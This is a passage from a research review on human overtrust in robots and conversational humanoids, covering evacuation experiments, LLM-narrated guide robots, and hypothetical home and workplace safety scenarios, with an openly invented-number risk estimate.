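Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) reported the 44% in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*. They recruited 240 people online and reused the virtual office from Nayyar and Wagner's 2019 study, in which the robot took a detour before the emergency and then directed people away from a running crowd. In pilot tests, 64% of people rated the robot's guidance on the detour as bad.

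The robot always asked, "Excuse me, would you like to follow me?" In three of the four conditions it added a reason. The researchers based the wording on a 1978 study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, which found that people often comply with a request that seems to include a reason, even if the reason contains no information. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| What the robot added to its request | Followed the robot |
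|---|---|
| No message at all (earlier experiment) | 7 of 59 (12%) |
| Nothing | 13 of 59 (22%) |
| "because I am a robot" | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 26 of 59 (44%) |

The paper's abstract concludes that even uninformative messages make people more likely to follow, but the evidence for this is weak. The empty reason did little better than the bare request, and neither result was significantly above the 12% from the 2019 study of robots and crowds. Other differences between the two groups of participants could also have contributed to any increase.

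The content of the message had a clearer effect. Twice as many people followed the robot when it claimed to know the closest exit as when it made only a bare request (p = 0.018). With that claim, 26 people followed the robot and 27 followed the crowd, even though the robot had visibly failed. That is close to the result of the 2019 study, in which 45% of people followed a silent robot against a crowd when it had made no mistake.

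The claim, like "This exit is closer" in the 2015 study, was not really true and was no evidence that the robot had improved. But people lost nothing by believing it, so the experiment measured their willingness to follow a robot that had failed, not their acceptance of bad directions.

Afterwards, about 47% of participants said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance, but only 31% had ended up in the corridor it pointed to. This mismatch is a reason for caution about studies that rely on questionnaires alone.

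In a second experiment, with 116 people, the researchers compared the short claim about the closest exit with a much longer explanation. The long version said that there was an emergency elsewhere in the building, that the robot knew where it was, and that it could use its camera to find an unblocked exit. It persuaded 39% of people, compared with 42% for the short one, and added about 7.5 seconds to evacuations. The paper gives a p-value of 0.004 for the delay, but the reported test statistic corresponds to about 0.05, so the delay is less certain than it appears.

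Nayyar and colleagues expected empty reasons to have more influence in a real evacuation, where people are under stress. They had built robots to test their results in a building, but the COVID-19 pandemic postponed the experiments. Wagner's group later ran a larger physical experiment, reported in *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation*, but it did not compare explanations.

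### A robot guide dog that describes its route

The evacuation robot used sentences that the researchers had written in advance, but a language model can describe what a robot is doing as it moves. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for a four-legged robot that guides blind people.

The robot's camera detects obstacles and estimates their distance, while a separate navigation program plans the route. The system converts this information into text for a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which has instructions to reply in eight words or fewer. The robot speaks the reply, for example "Chair on left, moving right". The language model therefore describes the navigation program's decisions, not its own.

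Twelve people walked along a hallway holding the robot's harness. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. Each person made six walks, two in each of three conditions:

- the robot described obstacles only, every three seconds;
- it described obstacles and its planned route, every three seconds;
- it described obstacles and its route every two seconds, using a longer record of what the camera had seen.

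After each walk, participants rated their trust in the robot and their satisfaction with its explanations on five-point scales. Average satisfaction was 3.74 when the robot described its route every three seconds, 3.26 when it did so every two seconds and 3.30 when it described only obstacles. Only the difference between the three-second and two-second conditions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Trust was also higher when the robot described its route every three seconds than every two (3.81 against 3.49), but that difference was not significant after the correction.

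Trust and satisfaction were almost perfectly correlated (0.949), but this does not show that good explanations cause trust, let alone overtrust. Participants rated both on the same form straight after the walk, so someone who had enjoyed it could have scored everything highly. The two measures also overlapped, because some of the trust questions were about how well the robot communicated. Even if better explanations raised trust, that trust might have been justified. The study did not compare trust with the robot's reliability, and it had no condition in which the robot stayed silent.

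In the two conditions with route information, the robot sometimes announced a turn that was not there. One sighted participant noticed that the robot's words and movements did not match and was less satisfied as a result. Some participants also had minor collisions with walls or support beams, which the camera software could not detect.

Both participants who were blind or visually impaired nevertheless said they found the robot more trustworthy because it sounded definite. One said it "knew what it was talking about, it wasn't guessing". It is unclear whether either of them heard any of the false announcements. Their comments are similar to the results of the trivia game, in which players relied on a model much more when it sounded certain. If a guide sounds equally definite about real and imaginary turns, its user can't tell from its tone which ones to doubt.

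### Conversation that raises trust without improving results

Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared two conversational styles in a robot that worked without a hidden operator. They used a Misty II, a small mobile robot whose dialogue system included a language model. Participants at Laurentian University in Canada were alone in a room with Misty and played investigators looking for a missing laboratory robot.

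First they had five minutes to identify a culprit among 24 suspects by asking Misty yes-or-no questions. Misty had the correct answers. Then they had ten minutes to work out the missing robot's location from cryptic computer logs. This time Misty had neither the solution nor access to the logs, so it could offer only general advice on how to read them.

The neutral version answered questions and occasionally said it was available. The responsive version offered help when people seemed to hesitate or struggle, and encouraged them with remarks such as "we can reason through this together". People reported significantly more trust in the responsive version when communication worked well enough, but their accuracy on the tasks did not differ reliably between the two versions.

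Higher trust without better results is consistent with a pleasant manner causing overtrust. But people may instead have trusted the neutral version too little, so that the responsive one brought their trust closer to the right level. The study was a small pilot, and because of dropouts and scheduling, people were not assigned to the two versions fully at random. Experimenters could adapt the second task to measure overreliance directly by having Misty make some wrong suggestions about the logs and counting how many people acted on them.

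The responsive robot's advantage shrank when spoken communication broke down. That could happen in an evacuation, where a robot that seems attentive in a quiet room might interrupt or misunderstand people because an alarm and a crowd make them harder to hear.

Conversation can also pressure people. In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), Pineda, Brown and Huang had a robot with a language model make small talk with people working with it. Some participants felt an "obligation" to respond, and the researchers warn that such a robot could create unwanted social pressure. Someone who feels rude ignoring a robot's question may also find it harder to ignore its directions, though the study did not test this.

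### What supports the claim about language models

Wang, Xu and colleagues (*How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots that use language models. They write that these models "often exacerbate overtrust and overreliance". They suggest that personalization and humanlike behaviour make people trust the robots more readily, and that confident speech can hide uncertainty.

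The review cites five studies for the claim. Their subjects are:

- how a robot wellbeing coach can recover from its mistakes;
- parents' involvement when a child learns with a robot;
- a robot that asks questions in university classes;
- how to tell from people's body language that they need an explanation;
- curiosity in a robot.

None of these topics is evacuation or physical guidance. The review does not report how often people followed a wrong robot or compare robots with and without a language model, so "often" overstates this evidence. It also describes most research in the field as exploratory, with widely varying methods and measures.

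Wang and colleagues also describe opposite effects. People may expect more from a robot than it can deliver when it speaks fluently but moves clumsily, and false statements by a language model can damage trust.

Mazzola and colleagues raise a similar concern in their position paper. They see language models as a promising way for robots to explain themselves in real time, but warn that these explanations could be convincing but wrong, or could misrepresent how the robot reached its decision. They present this as a risk for designers to manage and report no experiment on it.

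### An expressive robot that made mistakes

The Drexel University experiment with Pepper mentioned earlier is the best evidence that humanlike conversation does not protect a robot from the consequences of its errors. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) measured how the robot's mistakes affected people's brain activity, the hormone oxytocin in their saliva, their reported trust and the robot's influence on their decisions.

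According to George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it*, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours with the robot Pepper, talking about subjects such as travel and music and making decisions together. Pepper said the same words to all of them, but it made eye contact, nodded and gestured with some and stayed still with others. In a later interaction, it began to interrupt people, drift off topic and reason illogically. A sensor on each man's forehead tracked oxygen levels in the front of the brain, which rise with activity there.

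The robot's errors reliably reduced participants' trust in it and its influence on their decisions. When the expressive robot made errors, participants with higher oxytocin levels tended to trust it less and take its advice less often. The researchers suggest that oxytocin accompanied wariness here, although it is popularly associated with bonding.

Published accounts differ on how much the robot's expressiveness mattered. George Mason University says that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* says that people reported less trust in both versions, but that this loss of trust affected their behavior only with the expressive robot. Four of the researchers are more cautious in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), writing that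 errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains responded.

In all of these accounts, gestures and eye contact did not make people overlook the mistakes. The evidence that these behaviors made the mistakes more damaging to trust is weaker, because the errors came in a later interaction, when tiredness or boredom could also have lowered trust. The researchers tested their main pattern with the order varied and found support for it, which they describe as small.

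The experiment varied the robot's body language but not its words, so it did not test whether fluent explanations cause overtrust. The robot's mistakes were also social errors that are easy to notice, such as interrupting people. A robot that gives a polite and coherent reason for choosing the wrong corridor makes none of these errors.

### Reasons, excuses and human cues

There are three main reasons to think a language model would deepen overtrust. One is that it can address a person's particular doubt by giving reasons when asked, whereas an exit sign or a recorded message is the same for everybody. Someone who asks why they should not use the nearby door could get an answer about that door.

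The simulated evacuation supports this to some extent, because a claim about the exit persuaded more people than a bare request. But participants got one fixed sentence and could not question it, and the longer explanation persuaded no more people than the short one. In the study of written answers from the fictional model Theta, explanations increased acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. If spoken reasons have the same effect, they will help people when the robot's guidance is right but endanger them when it is wrong.

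A language model can also produce an excuse as soon as something goes wrong. In the on-screen office, apologies and promises worked best when the robot gave them at the moment of decision, even though they didn't explain why it had failed. An excuse that fits the specific mistake could work better, because it gives people a reason to disregard the mistake entirely.

The earlier worked example shows how large this effect could be. A person who starts out expecting the robot to be right about 93% of the time should lower that to about 75% after seeing it fail once. Suppose the robot then says that someone gave it the wrong room number. If the person is sure this is true, the failure says nothing about how well the robot navigates, and the estimate goes back to 93%. If they think the excuse has a probability q of being true, the estimate is

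0.93q + 0.75(1 − q).

If the person thinks a nearby exit sign is right 85% of the time, the robot looks better whenever q is above about 0.55. They will therefore go back to following the robot even if they think its excuse is only slightly more likely to be true than false. This is good reasoning if the excuse is true. But a language model can produce an equally plausible excuse when the real cause was a faulty map, and someone who doesn't know the robot cannot tell which is the case.

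The third reason is that conversation makes a robot seem more human. People who sound sure of the way have usually been there before, and people who apologize usually know what they did wrong, but a language model can produce the same words without that knowledge. Misty's encouraging remarks and the guide dog's definite tone are consistent with this argument, although neither study recorded anyone following a robot's bad advice as a result. The experiment with Pepper is evidence against it, at least for errors that people notice.

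### Exposed errors, higher expectations and delay

Fluent explanations may also make people trust a faulty robot less, because a robot that talks more has more chances to say something plainly wrong. When the robot guide dog announced a turn and then walked straight on, the person holding the harness could feel the mismatch within seconds. With a silent robot acting on the same mistaken information, the person would have had no mismatch to notice.

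This protection works only if people can discover the error in time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a study of written advice, found that people relied less on a consistently wrong model when they learned the truth after each round, but not without this feedback. In an evacuation, someone may not find out that an exit is blocked until they reach it.

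Fluent speech may also raise expectations, so that people judge a failure more harshly. Some accounts report that the expressive Pepper lost more trust, which fits this idea, as does the loss of trust in the feeding robot among people who had read good reviews of it. But in both cases, people had already seen the robot fail. Before any failure, higher expectations would make people more willing to follow, and a guide robot might have to direct someone only once.

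Finally, explanations take time. Nayyar and colleagues note that emergency personnel learn to avoid conversation because doing so saves time and makes people more likely to comply. The long explanation in their simulation added 7.5 seconds to evacuations that generally took 30 to 37 seconds. Live conversation could take even longer, since the robot has to hear a question and generate a reply. However, the short claim about the closest exit did not significantly slow people down, so a designer could keep most of the persuasive effect with little delay. A language model can also be brief, as the guide dog's eight-word limit shows.

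The results suggest that the effect of fluent explanations depends on whether people can check them before acting. Explanations should reduce overtrust when they make a mistake obvious, as the guide dog's false announcements did, and increase it when they concern something out of sight, such as a distant exit. The risk of overtrust is therefore probably greater in evacuations than in most of the settings where researchers have tested language-model robots. This is an inference from separate studies, none of which compared the two situations directly.

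### An experiment with a faulty robot in a building

A search found no study that combined a faulty physical robot, explanations from a language model and an emergency. An experiment to fill this gap would need four groups:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier error | Robot asks the person to follow it | Robot makes the same request and gives a reason |
| Earlier errors | Robot asks the person to follow it | Robot makes the same request and gives a reason |

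The robot should speak in every group, so that any difference comes from the reason it gives rather than the sound of a voice. A language model could write the reasons beforehand, and everyone would hear the same ones. The experimenters would measure whether each person goes where the robot directs them.

One detour is weak evidence of how reliable a robot is, so participants in the error groups could watch it run five short errands and go to the wrong place on two of them. Under the assumptions of the worked example, they should then expect it to be right about 67% of the time, compared with 75% after a single failure. The robot's expected accuracy would then be clearly below that of an exit sign that is right 85% of the time.

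When the alarm sounds, the robot would point away from a lit exit sign that participants had already read, and the way to that exit would be free of smoke. The robot's route could also lead to a real exit, so the experimenters wouldn't have to send anyone to a dead end. They could still learn whether people would follow a robot with a poor record, because participants have to decide before they can see where the route ends.

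The experiment would fail if nearly everyone followed the robot in every group. About 95% of people followed it in the largest physical evacuation experiment, which leaves almost no room for an explanation to raise the figure. Detecting a rise from 95% to 99% would take about 284 people per group. The researchers would need pilot tests to find a setting in which about half of people follow the faulty robot when it gives no reason. The on-screen results suggest that making the alternative exit easy to see and reach would help.

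With a starting rate of 50%, suppose explanations raised it to 70%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

n = [1.96√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84√(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / 0.2² ≈ 93,

where 0.6 is the average of the two rates. Four groups would need 372 people, more than three times as many as in the largest physical experiment so far.

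Even that would not be enough to show that explanations matter more after an error. For example, explanations might make no difference when the robot had made no earlier errors, with 80% of people following it either way, but raise the share who follow it from 50% to 70% after an error. Detecting the difference between these two effects would take about 153 people in each of the four groups, or 612 in total.

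Testing 372 participants for half an hour each would also take 186 hours, and news of the false alarm could spread long before the end. Running the experiment in several buildings, with participants who do not know each other, would reduce this risk.

A later version could let people question the robot and have a language model answer live. The researchers would need to record how long each conversation lasted and compare the robot's stated reasons with its navigation records. Without that comparison, they could not tell whether the robot had persuaded someone with the real reason for its route or with one the language model made up.

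## Humanoids that give safety-relevant instructions at home and at work

A humanoid can injure someone with its body, for example by falling on them, or with its words, for example by telling them to take a medicine they have already taken. Research and warnings mostly address injuries caused by the body. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety. The *Product Safe Use Statement and Disclaimer* from ENGINEAI, a Chinese manufacturer, requires five metres of clear space around a walking robot and explains how to put out a burning battery, but has no rule about acting on what a robot says. A Mint columnist (2026) who asked whether homes were ready for humanoids worried about falls, crushing grips and hackers, and wanted a physical off switch.

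An off switch can free someone from a humanoid's grip, but it can't undo a dose of medicine they have already swallowed on the robot's instructions. Staying five metres away doesn't protect people from wrong instructions either, because they can still hear the robot.

### What humanoids were doing in late 2026

Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Counterpoint Research figures in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places, where the robots often receive and guide visitors. AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, expected to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme park by the end of the year. Galbot's robots had moved from a trial to daily work in pharmacies. Factories and warehouses were still testing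 whether humanoids were useful.

Many humanoids do little work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 but only a few thousand were working. Most of the rest were for entertainment. Agility Robotics, an American company that makes warehouse humanoids, had three robots at its main customer. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that BMW used Figure's humanoid for ten months in 2025 to position metal parts for welding, and added safety barriers and partitions. Robots separated from workers in this way have few occasions to give them instructions.

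Humanoids for the home were rarer still. The best-known is NEO, from the American company 1X. In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) announced a price of $20,000 and first deliveries in 2026. In the first half of that year, 1X was still developing its product rather than shipping it widely, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026). Xpeng, which had begun mass production of its humanoid IRON, told reporters that such robots would one day do housework (Live Science, *Eerily humanlike AI-powered robot enters mass production in China*, 2026).

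Several of the humanoids on sale can hold a conversation:

- NEO has a built-in language model, and 1X's *NEO*, the product page, invites owners to "ask anything—history, recipes, or advice". The robot can also remember earlier conversations and give reminders.
- UBTECH's U1 series went on sale in June 2026. UBTECH (2026) reported 13,361 orders by the day of the launch, and markets the robots for companionship, elder care and psychological support as well as reception work. They can join in without anyone calling them by name.
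- The R1 from Unitree costs from $4,900 and has microphones and a speaker. The Unitree shop advertises a model that handles voice and images. Beijing Municipal Government's *Say Hi to Robot Buddies!* describes the R1 and its larger relative, the G1, as used mainly for voice interaction and performances.

None of these manufacturers advertises its humanoid as a source of instructions about medicine doses, fires or machinery. But 1X invites owners to ask its robot for advice, so an owner can ask how many tablets to take, and a visitor who has just followed a robot around a theme park may look to it for instructions when an alarm sounds.

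The closest case to a robot that gives health instructions at home is Robbie, a wheeled Stretch robot. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes how a University of New Hampshire laboratory runs Robbie in the apartment of Brian and Brenda Marquis. Brian has a brain injury and dementia. Robbie reminds him to take his medication, eat and drink, and leads him through exercises after asking whether he wants to do them. Robbie is not a humanoid, and humanoids were still far from useful in most homes.

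### What owners learn from watching a robot work

NEO's owners may find it hard to tell what the robot can do by itself. For chores it has not learned, they can book a 1X employee to control it remotely. In an early press test, an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled all of its movements, according to smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. The rings at NEO's ears change colour when an operator is connected, but a family that misses this signal could think the robot is folding the laundry by itself. Experimenters also control robots remotely in Wizard of Oz studies, which can make participants overestimate a robot's ability.

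Skill at housework is also poor evidence of whether a robot's advice is sound. Figure reported that its humanoid completed 56% of trials of tidying, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these results came from the company's own tests. An owner can see at once that a bed is badly made, but a fluent answer about a medicine gives no such sign when it is wrong.

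### Medicine, gas, fire and falls at home

The following cases are hypothetical. They differ most in how much time a person has to check the robot's instruction and whether there is anything to check it against.

A woman with a fever asks her robot whether she can take two more paracetamol tablets. To answer, the robot needs to know the strength of the tablets, her age and medical history, and everything she has taken in the past 24 hours. Suppose each tablet contains 500 mg, and her limit is 4 g a day, the usual maximum for a healthy adult. The robot saw her take four tablets (2 g), so it tells her that she can take two more. But it was charging in another room when she took two others, and she has also taken a cold remedy containing 1 g of paracetamol. She has already reached 4 g, and will reach 5 g if she follows the robot's advice.

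The robot was wrong because its record was incomplete. Its arithmetic was correct, and its explanation could have described its reasoning faithfully. The woman can find the error in a few minutes by reading both packets and counting the missing tablets, or by phoning a pharmacist, and a fever can usually wait that long. She is unlikely to check if the robot mentions her earlier doses, because an answer that includes some of her history sounds as if it is based on her full history.

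Someone who smells gas in the kitchen has less time to decide what to do, but also needs less information. If they ask the robot, it might answer that there is no leak and the smell is probably from the drain. 1X lists cameras and microphones for NEO but no gas sensor. A robot without a gas sensor would give the same answer whether or not gas was escaping, so its answer is not evidence, and a one-in-five chance of a leak would still be one in five afterwards.

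A person's sense of smell is a better guide to a gas leak than the robot, since gas companies add the smell to warn people. A robot could also do harm by recommending an extractor fan, because the switch might make a spark. The safe response is to leave without touching any switches and phone the gas emergency service from outside. A false alarm does little harm, so nobody needs to stay to find out whether the robot is right. Carbon monoxide is harder to detect because it has no smell. If a robot tells a family with headaches that they have a virus, they need a working alarm to find out if it is wrong, and opening a window or going outdoors is safer than waiting to see how the symptoms develop.

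In a kitchen fire, the right instruction can change within seconds. If oil catches fire in a pan, the robot would need to recognize that the fuel is oil, see whether the flames have reached the cupboards, and judge whether the person can safely reach a lid. Telling the person to put water on the fire would be dangerous, because water throws burning oil out of the pan. Covering the pan with a lid may be the right advice at first but wrong half a minute later, when the fire has spread and everyone should leave.

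A person facing a pan of burning oil has no time to look anything up, so they can check the robot's instruction only against what they see and what they already know about such fires. A long explanation added a few seconds to the simulated evacuation, and the same delay would be serious beside a burning pan. According to smartmania.cz, 1X will initially block NEO from cooking, so the robot should not start such a fire itself, but a person can still cook and ask it for help.

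A person who has just fallen may struggle to judge a robot's instructions. For example, a robot might tell an older man lying in the hallway that he looks unhurt and should try to stand. A camera can't show whether he has broken a hip, and the robot may have no record that he takes blood thinners, which make a knock to the head more dangerous. He can notice whether moving his leg hurts, but he may be confused or embarrassed and want to believe that he is fine.

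The opposite instruction can also harm him. If he is uninjured and the robot tells him to lie still until his daughter visits that evening, he could spend hours on a cold floor. He usually has a few minutes to phone someone before deciding whether to move, if he can reach a phone or the robot can call for him. The person he reaches can ask questions, but would also have to rely partly on what he tells them.

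### Evacuation, restarts and "the line is safe" at work

Evacuation is the workplace case closest to the fire experiment. The guide robots in shops and parks already lead visitors who do not know the building. If an alarm sounded, such a robot would need a current map and reports of where the fire is and which exits are blocked or crowded. Without a connection to the alarm system, it might send people along its usual tour route towards the smoke. It might also correctly identify the nearest exit but have no report that the exit is locked.

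Visitors can look for exit signs and see where the staff are going, but they may have only a minute, and few people in the fire experiment noticed the exit sign. An employee who has practised the route has a better basis for refusing to follow a robot. EngineAI's statement prohibits using its humanoids in fires, which gives staff who have read it a reason to ignore one that offers to lead them through smoke.

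Restarting a machine is different because production can wait. Suppose two technicians climb into a packaging machine to clear a jam. One comes out, and a robot beside the controls tells the operator that the jam is clear and the machine can start. The robot's camera may have seen one technician leave without seeing the other go in. Before saying the machine can start, the robot would need to account for both technicians, check that the guards are closed and make sure nobody is working on another part of the machine.

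The operator can look inside, call out and ask the technician who came out. Many workplaces also have each worker put a personal padlock on the machine's power switch and remove it only when they leave, so a remaining padlock would show that the robot is wrong. These checks take a minute or two, and the main pressure to skip them is lost production. The operator also faces little physical danger, so fear for their own safety may not make them cautious. As with the guests who poured juice into a friend's plant, someone else would suffer most of the harm.

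The statement "the line is safe" combines several claims. A robot might say it to a worker about to reach into a conveyor just because the control system shows a speed of zero. But the conveyor could be waiting for a sensor to detect the next box, and then start by itself. A stopped conveyor is safe to reach into only if someone has cut off its power, released any energy stored in springs or compressed air, and made sure that nobody can turn it back on.

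A worker can test this by putting their own lock on the switch and then pressing the start button to confirm that nothing moves. Asking the robot to explain itself may help less. "The speed is zero" is a true and faithful explanation, but it could convince someone who does not know the difference between a stopped machine and an isolated one. The line may also become unsafe within minutes of the robot's statement, and a worker who heard the first announcement might miss the correction.

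All three workplace cases have mostly yet to happen, because few humanoids worked in factories and warehouses in late 2026, and those that did often worked apart from people, though this may change. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expected humanoids to work outside safety cages within 18 months, before suitable standards were ready.

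### Children and their parents

A child often can't make the checks that protect an adult from bad instructions. A seven-year-old alone with a robot may be unable to read a medicine packet and may not know to leave when there is a smell of gas. Children also learn to follow instructions from the adults who look after them, and out of habit they may do the same with a robot that talks like one of those adults.

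UBTECH's donation plan makes this more than a remote possibility. The company planned to give away 100 U1 robots in 2026, as part of a programme for groups that include children growing up apart from their parents. It said the robots would copy the face and voice of a chosen person and provide companionship and psychological support. If that person is the child's mother, the child could hear an instruction in her voice that she never gave, and would have an obvious reason to obey it. However, UBTECH did not present the robots as safety advisers, and no experiment described above tested how a copied face and voice affect compliance.

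Borenstein, Wagner and Howard surveyed parents about pediatric health-care robots because parents decide whether to bring a robot into the home and how closely to supervise it. The researchers were concerned that parents, other caregivers and children might overtrust the robots. They have raised a similar worry about self-driving cars, which parents might use to send a child alone to a grandparent's house.

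Such a survey can record whether parents expect to trust a robot, but not what they would do if it gave a wrong instruction. The evacuation simulations showed that what people say can be a poor guide to their own behaviour. Parents' answers are an even weaker guide to what a child would do alone with the robot.

EngineAI requires a guardian to accompany any minor who uses its robots. That rule addresses falls and collisions, but an attentive guardian could also overrule bad advice from the robot. A child who lives apart from both parents is less likely to have a guardian nearby.

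### Older adults, people alone and employees

For someone with dementia, following a robot can be sensible. If Brian Marquis cannot remember whether he has taken a tablet and the robot has an accurate record, ignoring the robot could mean a missed dose or a double one. Following it becomes a problem when the record is wrong. When a healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory in the experiment mentioned earlier, participants' most common explanation was that the person had made a mistake. A carer may assume the same about someone with dementia, and because that assumption will usually be correct, the carer can easily dismiss the patient when the patient is right.

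There are good reasons to use robots in care despite this risk. Market Business News cites a 2025 review of 41 studies of robots for older people, which reported benefits for depression and quality of life but also concerns about usability and safety. The Marquises had struggled to find enough human help. Someone who would otherwise get no reminders may be safer with a robot that sometimes makes mistakes.

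A robot's appearance may affect what older users expect of it. Aaron Edsinger, head of the company that makes Stretch, told the Associated Press that people would expect far more of a humanoid-looking robot. Momotaz Begum, whose laboratory runs Robbie, said that its look had not mattered. Both may be right, because Edsinger was talking about first expectations and Begum about what her team learned over time. The drone experiments found little difference between a humanoid and a machine without human features, but their participants met the robot only once.

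People who live alone have no one else at home to notice a mistake. UBTECH says more than 90 million adults in China live alone, and it promotes its robots partly to them. In the medicine case, a husband might mention the cold remedy. But having other people around does not always make someone more careful. Groups at the Harvard dormitories admitted the plain robot more often than individuals did, and members of a family could likewise assume that someone else had checked a robot's advice. A second person helps most if they have separate information or the confidence to disagree.

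An employee may follow a robot because refusing it seems like refusing the employer. The file-renaming robot had no power over its participants, and more than half got out of the task. A worker whose manager installed a robot to speed up production risks more by refusing. Stopping the line because the robot might be wrong costs the company money immediately, while following the robot usually costs it nothing. The worker may also reasonably assume that the company tested the robot before putting it beside a dangerous machine.

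Little direct evidence shows how strong this effect would be. In the online study of imagined requests, a specialist's involvement made people only modestly more willing to comply, but those participants had no job to protect. The employee also has advantages that a visitor lacks, such as training, colleagues and knowledge of the machine. Whether they use those advantages will depend partly on how their manager treats people who stop work for a false alarm.

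### An estimate with invented numbers

The number of people hurt by following wrong instructions depends on four quantities. Let N be the number of safety-relevant instructions a robot gives in a year, e the share that are wrong, f the share of wrong instructions that people follow, and h the share of those that cause an injury. The expected number of injuries per home each year is

N × e × f × h.

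No study has measured these quantities for household humanoids, so the following inputs are invented. If a robot gives 200 such instructions a year, 1% are wrong, people follow 70% of the wrong ones, and 1% of those cause an injury, then

200 × 0.01 × 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.014.

A single home would have an injury about once in 71 years on average, but 100,000 such homes would have about 1,400 injuries a year. A family could therefore reasonably conclude from its own experience that its robot was safe, even while the manufacturer faced a serious problem.

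The average also does not show which instructions people question. Suppose only one instruction in ten concerns something serious, such as a dose or a fire, and wrong instructions on other subjects never hurt anyone. If 10% of the serious errors that people follow cause an injury, the average risk from following a wrong instruction is still 1%. The number of injuries then depends on how people respond to the serious errors.

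| Invented assumptions | Injuries a year in 100,000 homes |
|---|---|
| People follow 70% of wrong instructions, all equally risky | 1,400 |
| People follow 35% of wrong instructions, all equally risky | 700 |
| One instruction in ten is serious, and people follow 95% of wrong serious ones | 1,900 |
| One instruction in ten is serious, and people follow 30% of wrong serious ones | 600 |

Halving compliance with wrong instructions halves the injuries, as the second row shows, but only if people keep following the correct ones. If they cannot tell the two apart and follow half as many of both, each household ignores about 69 more correct instructions a year and avoids acting on 0.7 wrong ones. Such general suspicion of robots causes more injuries than it prevents if ignoring a correct instruction leads to an injury more than about once in 10,000 times, which could easily be the case.

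Many robots may also make the same error at once. If a faulty software update made every robot give the same wrong instruction once, it would cause 700 injuries across 100,000 homes, using the original figures for compliance and harm. Mistaken advice from relatives and neighbours also does harm, but it seldom reaches that many homes in the same week.

Of the four inputs, the experiments mainly help estimate f, and their results vary widely. Two of the six people whom a physical robot directed to a dark room went in. In the 2023 smoke-alarm experiment with 112 participants, about 95% followed the robot towards a distant, less familiar exit, though that instruction was not wrong in the sense used here. Participants making the drone decisions changed 58% to 67% of the identifications that their robot disputed. A value of 70% for f is plausible, but so are much lower and much higher values.

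### How far the experiments apply to daily use

The experiments resemble a shop or theme park much more than a home. A visitor meets a guide robot briefly in an unfamiliar building and has little to judge it by except its behaviour and the sign on its body. The finding that most people will follow a physical robot to an unfamiliar exit probably applies in shops and theme parks, although it comes mainly from one research group. At home, people know where the doors are, so they may resist a robot that points the wrong way. They may still defer to it about a medicine, because they feel less sure of the answer.

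The choice of participants limits what the results show about the people most at risk. The 2016 experiment relied mostly on college students, although a small later evacuation and Salem's study included a wider range of ages. None of these experiments tested children, people with dementia, or workers whose jobs depended on cooperating with the robot. An older person might be less used to robots and so more cautious, or might depend on one so heavily that refusing seems impossible. The existing evidence does not show which is more common.

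Short encounters leave out most of what a household would learn. At the invented error rate of 1%, about 37% of homes would receive 100 instructions, half a year's worth, without a single wrong one. A family in one of those homes could reasonably conclude that the robot is right about 99% of the time. That would be correct on average but misleading if nearly all of the instructions had been routine and the next one concerned a gas leak. Families would also miss some errors, since a slightly wrong dose of medicine may have no visible effect.

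People in the feeding-robot study checked less often as the imagined weeks passed, which suggests that routine success could weaken safeguards at home. But someone who actually lives with a robot for a year might instead learn its weaknesses, as people do with an unreliable car. Only observation over months of real use could show whether experience makes people's trust better calibrated or merely higher.

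The robots have also changed. The 2016 guide was a wheeled machine with pointing arms, and Salem's robot could not hold the kind of conversation that 1X and UBTECH advertise. Newer robots can respond to a person's doubts, which may make them harder to refuse, but the person can also question them and uncover a contradiction. The older results are good evidence that a robot does not need fluent speech for people to follow it, but they don't show how often people would comply with a conversational humanoid.

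Advice about doses is closer to the studies of written answers on a screen, in which explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Applying those results to a robot beside the medicine cabinet is an inference. There is even less evidence for the restart and "line is safe" cases. Accidents with autopilots and ship navigation show that trained workers can rely on a faulty machine with disastrous results, but those machines carried out a task themselves and did not tell a worker that it was safe to reach inside.

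A search found no documented injury from following a humanoid's instruction. This is weak evidence that the danger is small, because few homes have conversational humanoids. On the invented figures above, 100 homes would have an average of 1.4 injuries a year, with about a one-in-four chance of none in a given year. Such injuries would also be easier to miss than those caused by a robot falling on someone, because a hospital that treats an overdose may record only the drug and the amount unless the patient mentions that a humanoid recommended it.

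## Ways to reduce overtrust and what they cost

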